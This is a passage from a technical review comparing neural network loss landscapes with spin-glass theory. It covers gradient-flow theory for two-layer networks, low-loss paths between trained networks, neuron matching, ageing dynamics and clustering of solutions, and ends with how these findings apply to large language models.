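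Montanari and Urbani keep the full covariance of a two-layer network, including all overlaps between neurons, and follow gradient flow through time. Their theory becomes exact for the Gaussian version of the errors when n and D go to infinity together. In this limit, the output weights, each neuron's overlap with the hidden directions in the data, and the overlap between neuron i at one time and neuron j at another no longer depend on the random draw. As functions of time, they solve a closed set of equations similar to those of Cugliandolo and Kurchan for spin glasses.

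The number of equations would normally grow with the number of neurons m. But if all neurons start with the same output weight and random directions, they remain statistically interchangeable, so one function describes the correlation of any neuron with itself and another describes the correlation between any two different neurons. With one hidden direction in the data, four functions are enough for any m. The calculation is feasible because of the same symmetry under reordering neurons that makes the landscape anisotropic.

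Montanari and Urbani let the labels depend on one hidden direction, plus noise with standard deviation τ. They averaged the outputs of the neurons and gave each neuron an output weight of order 1 at the start. With a fixed number of examples per weight, large networks go through three stages:

| Time | Training error | Test error | Output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to order 1 | Falls quickly | Falls with the training error | Order 1 |
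| Between 1 and m | Falls slowly | Nearly constant | Grow |
| Order m and later | Falls to 0 | Rises | Reach order √m |

In the first stage, the neurons turn towards the hidden direction. If the labels come from a function of the same form as the neurons, both errors approach the noise level τ²/2, which is 0.045 for τ = 0.3. In the last stage, the network fits the noise, and its neurons' overlap with the hidden direction falls to order 1/√m. Montanari and Urbani call this feature unlearning.

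The network takes so long to fit noise because its output weights first have to grow. A theorem of Peter Bartlett shows that the network can fit noise of size τ only if its average output weight is at least τ·√(αm)/L, where m is the number of neurons, α is the number of examples per hidden-layer weight, and L depends on the activation. For α = 0.3 and m = 10,000, that is about 55τ/L. The output weights grow slowly and the rest of the network adjusts to them quickly, so at any moment the training error is close to the value it would reach if we froze the output weights. At a fixed α, larger networks start to overfit later.

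Montanari and Urbani proved part of this picture for actual networks, without the Gaussian approximation. They showed that the output weights grow at most linearly with time. If the activation is bounded, this keeps the gap between test and training error small for times much shorter than m^(1/4). For m = 10,000 neurons, m^(1/4) is 10, while the Gaussian theory predicts that overfitting starts at a time of order 10,000.

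If the output weights start at order √m, the network first learns roughly the best linear approximation of the labels. The neurons then move only at right angles to the hidden direction, so the training error falls but the test error does not. In an example with covariance function 0.9q + 0.5q² and τ = 0.3, the test error stays at 0.295 + 0.25γ², where γ√m is the initial output weight. This is at least six times the noise level, which the network reaches from the other initialization.

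Training on pure noise from small output weights again gives an isotropic landscape. At times of order √m, the neurons influence one another only through their common output weight, and each follows the same equations as a mixed spherical spin glass. The spin glass describes a single neuron with D weights, not the whole network. The training error hardly changes during this period.

The theory also agrees with actual networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, which moves in discrete steps. In networks with 200 inputs that learned a hidden direction, the output weights and errors closely followed the predicted curves.

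## Testing the predictions on trained networks

Nobody knows the covariance function of a real network's loss, so we can't calculate the landscape's depth or complexity and compare them with measurements. Researchers instead measure properties that should differ between a glassy landscape and an overparametrised one, where the network has enough weights to bring a sum of squares to zero. In the table, the pure 3-spin model represents the glassy case.

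| Measurement | Pure 3-spin landscape | Overparametrised sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| Final losses of separate runs | Bunch just above −1.633 per parameter, short of the ground state at −1.657 | Zero, up to the precision of the stopping rule |
| Best path between two solutions | Climbs by an amount proportional to d | Flat, if the solution set is connected |
| Movement of the weights late in training | Keeps slowing down | Steady diffusion along the solution set |
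| Overlaps between solutions | An empty range between groups | No empty range |

### The spread of final losses

Sagun, Güney and colleagues (2014), in *Explorations on high dimensional landscapes*, first tested the spin-glass prediction on a spin glass, the pure 3-spin model. For each size, they ran gradient descent 5,000 times and stopped when the gradient's length fell below about 10⁻⁵. The final energies varied widely and were often high in small landscapes, but fell in a narrow band just above −1.633 in large ones. The complexity there is only 0.0132, so a landscape with 100 variables has about e^1.3 ≈ 4 minima, too few to form a band.

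They found a similar band for a function of three separate vectors, Σ G_ijk u_i v_j w_k, at lower energies, but had no theoretical value to compare it with. Huang and Sellke's multi-species formula now gives a depth of 2√2 ≈ 2.83 when all three vectors move at the same speed, in units where the ordinary band lies at 1.633.

For neural networks, Sagun and colleagues trained a teacher on half of the MNIST training images. It had two hidden layers and made 211 mistakes on the 10,000 test images. They then labelled the other half of the training images with the teacher's output probabilities and trained students of several sizes on them:

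| Hidden units in the student | Training cost | Test mistakes | Standard deviation of test mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 0.0183 | 326 | 11.3 |
| 250 and 150 | 0.0172 | 276 | 7.6 |
| 500 and 300 | 0.0170 | 265 | 6.6 |
| 1,200 and 1,200 | 0.0168 | 257 | 5.2 |

The spread halves while the number of weights grows 57-fold. Both kinds of landscape allow this, so the cost at which the runs stop is more informative. Sagun and colleagues argued that a student at least as large as the teacher could copy it and reach zero cost, so the runs must have stopped at 0.017 because of a floor like the spin glass's.

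But if the students' cost was the cross-entropy used for the teacher, its minimum is the average entropy of the teacher's probabilities, not zero. A teacher that gives 99.76% to one digit and the rest to another produces labels with an entropy of 0.017, so the students may have reached the global minimum.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) studied larger networks in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*. They trained ten copies of each of 14 image classifiers on each of two datasets and reported standard deviations below 10% for all losses and error rates. This is compatible with the narrowing spread that Choromanska and colleagues saw in small MNIST networks, but it is too coarse to show whether the spread keeps shrinking as networks grow.

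The prediction for overparametrised networks can fail too. Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024), in *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, trained networks with six hidden layers to separate even from odd MNIST digits. With about 45 or more neurons per layer, the loss could fall to around 10⁻¹⁰, compared with about 10⁻² for smaller networks. Whether a run reached this low loss depended strongly on its random initialisation, even in the larger networks.

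That transition came at 0.18 weights per image, or 5.6 images per weight, whereas n random equations in d unknowns have no exact solutions once n exceeds d. The comparison is loose because the hinge loss is zero once an output has the right sign and is large enough, so each image imposes an inequality instead of an equation. Real labels are also easier to fit than random ones.

### Paths between solutions

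The loss barrier between two networks is the highest loss on a path between them minus the loss at its ends. There are two conventions for the second term, which differ only when the end losses are unequal. *BUMP* (2026) subtracts the average of the two end losses, while *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) subtracts the value interpolated between them. If the loss rises steadily from 0.01 to 0.03 along the path, the barrier is 0.01 in the first convention and zero in the second.

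Draxler and colleagues searched for the lowest path with a method from chemistry, the nudged elastic band:

1. Place a few points, called pivots, on the straight line between the two networks.
2. Move each pivot downhill, but only at right angles to the path, so that it cannot slide back towards either end.
3. Space the pivots evenly again after each step.
4. Wherever the loss between two pivots rises well above the interpolated value, insert another pivot.
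5. Repeat for 14 cycles, while reducing the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001.

One path costs about as much computing time as training one network. Each of these networks was a different solution, since the sets of images that two of them misclassified overlapped by at most 70% for the deeper architectures. The results include:

| Network | Dataset | Training loss at the ends | Highest training loss on the path | Rise in test error on the path |
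|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, one layer of 12 channels | CIFAR-10 | 0.543 | 0.638 | 2.2 points |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.5 points |
| DenseNet-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.0005 | 0.0026 | 0.2 points |
| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-100 | 0.043 | 0.298 | 2.0 points |
| DenseNet-100 | CIFAR-100 | 0.005 | 0.022 | 0.8 points |

ResNets and DenseNets are deep networks with connections that skip layers, and the number after each name is the depth. An untrained network has a loss of about 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100, so all these barriers look small by comparison.

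A small barrier on this scale does not rule out a spin glass. In the 3-spin model, a path from the ground state to another minimum must climb by at least 0.25% of the descent from a random point to the ground state. This minimum climb is 2.0% for degree 10 and keeps rising with the degree. The mapping of Choromanska and colleagues would give these deep networks a degree of 20 or more. Their barriers on CIFAR-10 are between 0.1% and 0.7% of the untrained loss, which is too low for a spin glass of that degree. The ResNets' barriers on CIFAR-100 are between 3% and 6%, which is high enough. The search gives only upper bounds on the barriers, so the high values are weaker evidence than the low ones.

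Draxler and colleagues also saved computation by joining paths. A path from A to B followed by one from B to C gives a path from A to C that is no higher than the higher of the two. Nine paths connecting ten networks are therefore enough to put upper bounds on the barriers between all 45 pairs. The same rule makes barrier heights ultrametric in every landscape, even a simple one, so a tree drawn from barrier heights is not evidence of Parisi's tree.

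They attribute the flat paths to spare capacity. Suppose a network needs two hidden neurons, and another solution has the same two in the opposite order. The direct path between these solutions passes through networks that make mistakes. With a third neuron, we can copy the second neuron into the third and let the copy do its work. The second neuron can then become a copy of the first and take over its work, which frees the first to take over from the third. The output never changes. In work they cite, a network with three hidden neurons had high barriers, which disappeared when the network had more neurons.

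In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (2018), Garipov and colleagues independently reported low-loss paths on the same two datasets. Benton, Maddox and colleagues later found, in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (2021), that such paths are part of low-loss regions with many dimensions, which connect many independently trained networks at once.

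Later work extended the finding beyond image classifiers. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) covers generative and contrastive models, and *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) covers networks that learned to add numbers modulo 97. In the second study, the loss stayed below 0.0015 and the accuracy above 99.85% along the paths between independently trained networks. Ten repetitions gave almost the same result.

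### Straight lines and matched neurons

Straight lines between minima are a stricter test. In the 3-spin model, if two orthogonal minima both have depth 1.657, the cross terms in the energy of their sum vanish because both points are stationary. The midpoint, rescaled to lie on the sphere, then has depth 1.657/√2 ≈ 1.17, so the barrier is 29% of the minima's depth.

*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* reports that the straight line between two trained networks also has a high barrier at its midpoint, unless the networks shared the early part of their training or their neurons were matched first.

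Ainsworth and colleagues introduced weight matching, which reorders the second network's neurons to bring its weights as close as possible to the first network's. According to *BUMP*, they found pairs with no barrier after matching. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) traces the underlying conjecture to work from 2022, which proposed that a straight low-loss line connects most pairs of solutions found by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) after a suitable reordering of neurons.

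If the conjecture holds, many apparently separate valleys are copies of one valley. But matching may not always be necessary. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* found that as networks were widened, the average of two unmatched ones steadily improved until it performed as well as the originals. So if the loss stays flat along the line between two wide networks, that doesn't show that matching removed the barrier.

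Other architectures have more to match. Mixture-of-experts networks divide work among several subnetworks, or experts, which must also be matched. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) found straight low-loss lines after matching them. Transformers, the standard architecture for language models, have continuous symmetries as well as reorderings, and *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) used these to lower the barrier. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) uses gradient descent to learn the best rotations and invertible transformations, and applies them to publicly available models.

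### When barriers remain

A network wide enough to fit its data can still have a disconnected set of zero-loss solutions. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) constructs narrow networks where this happens and proves that different optimisers end in different parts of the set, separated by a loss barrier. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) uses how well shallow ReLU networks approximate functions to derive how quickly barriers decay. The theorem applies to curved paths, not straight ones.

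*Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* also trained language models from scratch and connected them in pairs. It first rewrote both models in each pair in a standard form that removes several symmetries. The path produced by an earlier method still had a substantial barrier. Using two straight segments joined at a trainable bend reduced the barrier considerably.

The spherical negative perceptron is a simpler model in which physicists can calculate barriers. A solution is a unit vector w in d dimensions whose inner products with n random inputs are all at least κ, where κ is negative. In 2023, Brandon Annesi and colleagues found that the solution set is star-shaped when n/d is low. A rare kind of solution, whose inner products stay well above κ, is connected to most other solutions by the shortest arc on the sphere. Their simulations suggested that this structure breaks down at higher n/d.

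At the midpoint of the arc between two orthogonal solutions, each inner product is the sum of the two original values divided by √2. If κ = −1 and both values are −1, the midpoint value is −1.41, so the midpoint is not a solution. If one of the solutions has no value below −0.4, the lowest possible value at the midpoint is −1.4/1.41 ≈ −0.99, which is allowed. Two arbitrary solutions can then be connected by a path that bends at a solution of this kind, much like the bent paths between language models.

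### Slowing down and ageing

Physicists test for glassy dynamics by recording the weights at a waiting time t_w and measuring how far they have moved by time t_w + t. A system is ageing if it takes longer to move the same distance when t_w is larger.

*Comparing Dynamics* (2018), by Marco Baity-Jesi and colleagues, ran this test on four networks and on the 3-spin model. The 3-spin model started from a random configuration and evolved at a temperature of 0.71 (0.5 in the convention with the extra ½ in the covariance), which is below the 0.87 at which it falls out of equilibrium. Its mean-square displacement first rose to a plateau, where the system was partly frozen, and left the plateau later for larger t_w. Its energy stayed above the ground state.

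The networks ranged from a convolutional network with 60,000 weights to a ResNet with about 20 million, trained with SGD on MNIST and CIFAR images. In all of them, the loss was nearly constant at first, then fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time, and finally approached zero. The networks aged like the glass in the second stage and stopped ageing in the third. There, dividing the displacement curves for different t_w by the strength of the gradient noise made them coincide, and they had the shape of ordinary diffusion, with no plateau. The match was less good for the ResNet, whose runs were too short to reach a clean final stage.

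One of the four networks had a single hidden layer of 10,000 neurons, in a setting similar to one where earlier theory rules out bad minima. It also aged, so ageing is not evidence of barriers. The same is true in the spin glass, where ageing comes from the decreasing number of downhill directions.

Baity-Jesi and colleagues then reduced this network to 10 hidden neurons and trained it on CIFAR-10. The loss no longer reached zero, and the displacement curves coincided at short times and separated later, as they do in a glass. They conjectured a phase transition between an easy, overparametrised phase and a hard, glassy one.

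Kerr Winter and Janssen studied about 10,000 small networks with 4,830 to 34,522 weights each. After an initial period of SGD, they switched to Langevin dynamics at a temperature T and measured how long it took for 10% of the weights to move more than a small fixed distance.

| Network | Time at high T | Time at low T | Ageing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too small to fit the data | Proportional to 1/T | Independent of T | At low T |
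| Penalty on large weights | Proportional to 1/T | Independent of T | At low T, stronger |
| Overparametrised, no penalty | Proportional to 1/T | Proportional to 1/T | None |

In a structural glass, such as window glass, this time grows enormously on cooling, and particles stay trapped for a long time in cages formed by their neighbours. Neither happened in the networks. The only plateau in the displacement also appeared at zero temperature, so thermal escape from a cage could not explain it.

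The overparametrised networks showed no ageing here, while those in *Comparing Dynamics* did. The two results are compatible because Kerr Winter and Janssen started measuring after SGD had brought the networks close to zero loss, by which point ageing had also stopped in the earlier experiment. The results do disagree for undersized networks, where both groups saw ageing but only the earlier one saw curves suggesting that the weights were trapped.

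One of their checks shows that we can easily mistake an ordinary effect for a glassy one. With a penalty on large weights, the fraction of weights that stayed in place levelled off at a value proportional to T^(−0.48), close to the T^(−0.5) in a theory of glasses. They then calculated the effect of the penalty alone, without any data, and got an exponent of −0.5 and similar values for the fraction.

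The penalty also produced a transition like the one that Fyodorov and Le Doussal calculated for a random function with a confining term. When the penalty's strength λ was above about 0.03, every run ended with all weights at zero. Below it, the runs ended at different points. Some of these points could be the same network with its neurons reordered, since the distances were measured without matching neurons. But the runs also had different final losses, and reordering neurons doesn't change the loss.

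### Clusters among trained networks

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Loss Landscapes through the Lens of Spin Glass Theory*, looked directly for groups of solutions. They trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST up to 200 times from random starts, using the Adam optimiser, and computed the distance between every pair of solutions. With up to 256 hidden neurons, the distribution of distances had a single peak. With 512 neurons it had several peaks, and with 1,024 it had five. They then grouped the solutions with a hierarchical clustering algorithm and compared the result with replica symmetry breaking.

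The controls do not support that comparison. The step meant to remove the effect of reordered neurons applies the clustering algorithm to the list of solutions, which reorders the solutions but not the neurons within each network.

Unless we match their neurons first, even copies of a single solution look unrelated. If we shuffle 1,024 neurons at random, one of them stays in place on average. If the neurons' weight vectors are nearly orthogonal, the overlap between the original and the shuffled network is about 0.001. Shuffling hides groups instead of creating them, so the five peaks probably have another cause.

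Differences in the lengths of the weight vectors could produce several peaks in the distances between solutions. If all solutions are orthogonal, and half the runs end with weight vectors of length 10 and the other half with length 12, the distances are 14.1, 15.6 and 17.0. This gives three peaks without any groups of nearby solutions. Three different lengths can give six peaks. This cannot happen on the sphere, where all points have the same length.

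The clustering method itself also creates a hierarchy. It assigns each pair of solutions the distance at which their clusters merge, and such distances are ultrametric for any data. In the network with 256 neurons, the original distances showed no obvious structure, yet the matrix of cluster distances had several clear blocks. The peaks did not appear when Liao and colleagues trained with SGD, so if they reflect a property of the solutions, that property depends on the optimiser.

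A real test would match the neurons of each pair, rescale the weights to a common length, and then apply the ultrametric condition to triples of the original distances. Comparing the networks' predictions instead of their weights avoids the symmetries. Draxler and colleagues did this with the misclassified images.

*A Spin Glass Characterization of Neural Networks* (Li, 2025) instead treats the neurons as the variables, each with a value of +1 or −1, and a trained network's weights as the couplings between them. At each of many temperatures, Li draws 1,000 random configurations and computes their average absolute overlap. For three layers of 256 neurons, trained networks had clearly higher overlaps than untrained ones below a temperature of about 2.5. The overlaps kept rising after the loss and accuracy had levelled off, and noisy labels shifted the rise to higher temperatures.

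Reordered copies are not a problem for this method, because all the configurations come from the same network. But the overlaps describe patterns of activity in one network, not how different trained networks are arranged. A high average overlap also can't establish a hierarchy of patterns, because a simple magnet, in which all spins agree, has an average absolute overlap near 1 at low temperature, compared with about 0.03 for 768 unrelated random spins. Finding replica symmetry breaking would require examining the whole distribution of overlaps and how it changes with the number of neurons.

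### Four sources of error

Spin-glass predictions hold for large d, and a small network can behave quite differently. *The energy landscape of a simple neural network* (2017) studied a network with 136 weights. Its landscape was flat and slightly bumpy, with a sudden drop close to the global minimum, so gradient descent rarely had a slope to follow. To test whether such features persist in larger networks, we need to increase the number of weights and the number of examples together, keeping their ratio fixed. Kerr Winter and Janssen did not do this because it required too much computation.

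Weight lengths can also distort barriers on straight lines between networks. The average of two orthogonal vectors of equal length has 71% of that length. In a ReLU network with three layers of weights and no biases, the output is proportional to the cube of a common scale factor, so shortening every layer to 71% leaves 35% of the output. The loss can then be high at the midpoint only because the outputs are too small. Matching neurons reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. If two matched neurons have a correlation of 0.5, their average has only 75% of the variance. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* describes rescaling the activations after averaging as a known repair.

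**Symmetry copies.** Like reordering, rescaling produces copies of a network. In a ReLU network, multiplying all the weights in one layer by 10 and dividing those in the next by 10 leaves the output unchanged. This creates a continuous family of equivalent networks that can be far apart, and flat directions that don't depend on the data. Huang and Deng attribute the connected valleys of trained networks to such symmetries, but these cannot be the whole explanation, because Draxler and colleagues found paths between networks that made different mistakes.

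The order parameter α describes near-minima drawn at random with a probability that depends only on their energy. Training doesn't draw them this way. In the negative perceptron, a random draw would practically never find the high-margin solutions at the centre of the star, but many algorithms end in the region around them. Overlaps between training runs therefore cannot be used to estimate α, and a flat path between two trained networks does not show that typical solutions are connected.

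### From small networks to the models of 2026

Most of the evidence for flat paths comes from image classifiers that can fit their training data almost perfectly. Language models usually cannot fit theirs that closely. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* trained its models on about 983 million tokens (pieces of text), a little more than 20 per weight, following a common rule for training language models. No model can predict every token of natural text, so the loss cannot reach zero.

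In this respect, language models resemble the network with 10 hidden neurons, which looked glassy, more than the large classifiers. But that network was also too small to learn its task well. Plentiful data can simplify a landscape even when the loss stays above zero, as Montanari and Saeed proved for models with a single weight vector. Also, when a language model is trained on most of its text only once, training is closer to descending the expected loss than to descending the loss on a fixed sample, so the randomness of the sample matters less.

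There are few direct measurements in this regime. Bent paths between language models suggest that the barriers between them are low, though those models had fewer than 50 million weights. Researchers have run straight-line tests on publicly available models with billions of weights, but these mainly show how much of an apparent barrier is due to symmetry.

Ageing and clustering experiments are much further in scale from current models. The deepest network in *Comparing Dynamics* had about 20 million weights, and the largest one in which Liao and colleagues reported clusters had 814,090. The computation required is a serious obstacle to testing larger networks, since Liao and colleagues' histogram needed 200 independently trained networks. For models that take months and large computing clusters to train, researchers will probably have to rely on comparing a few models.
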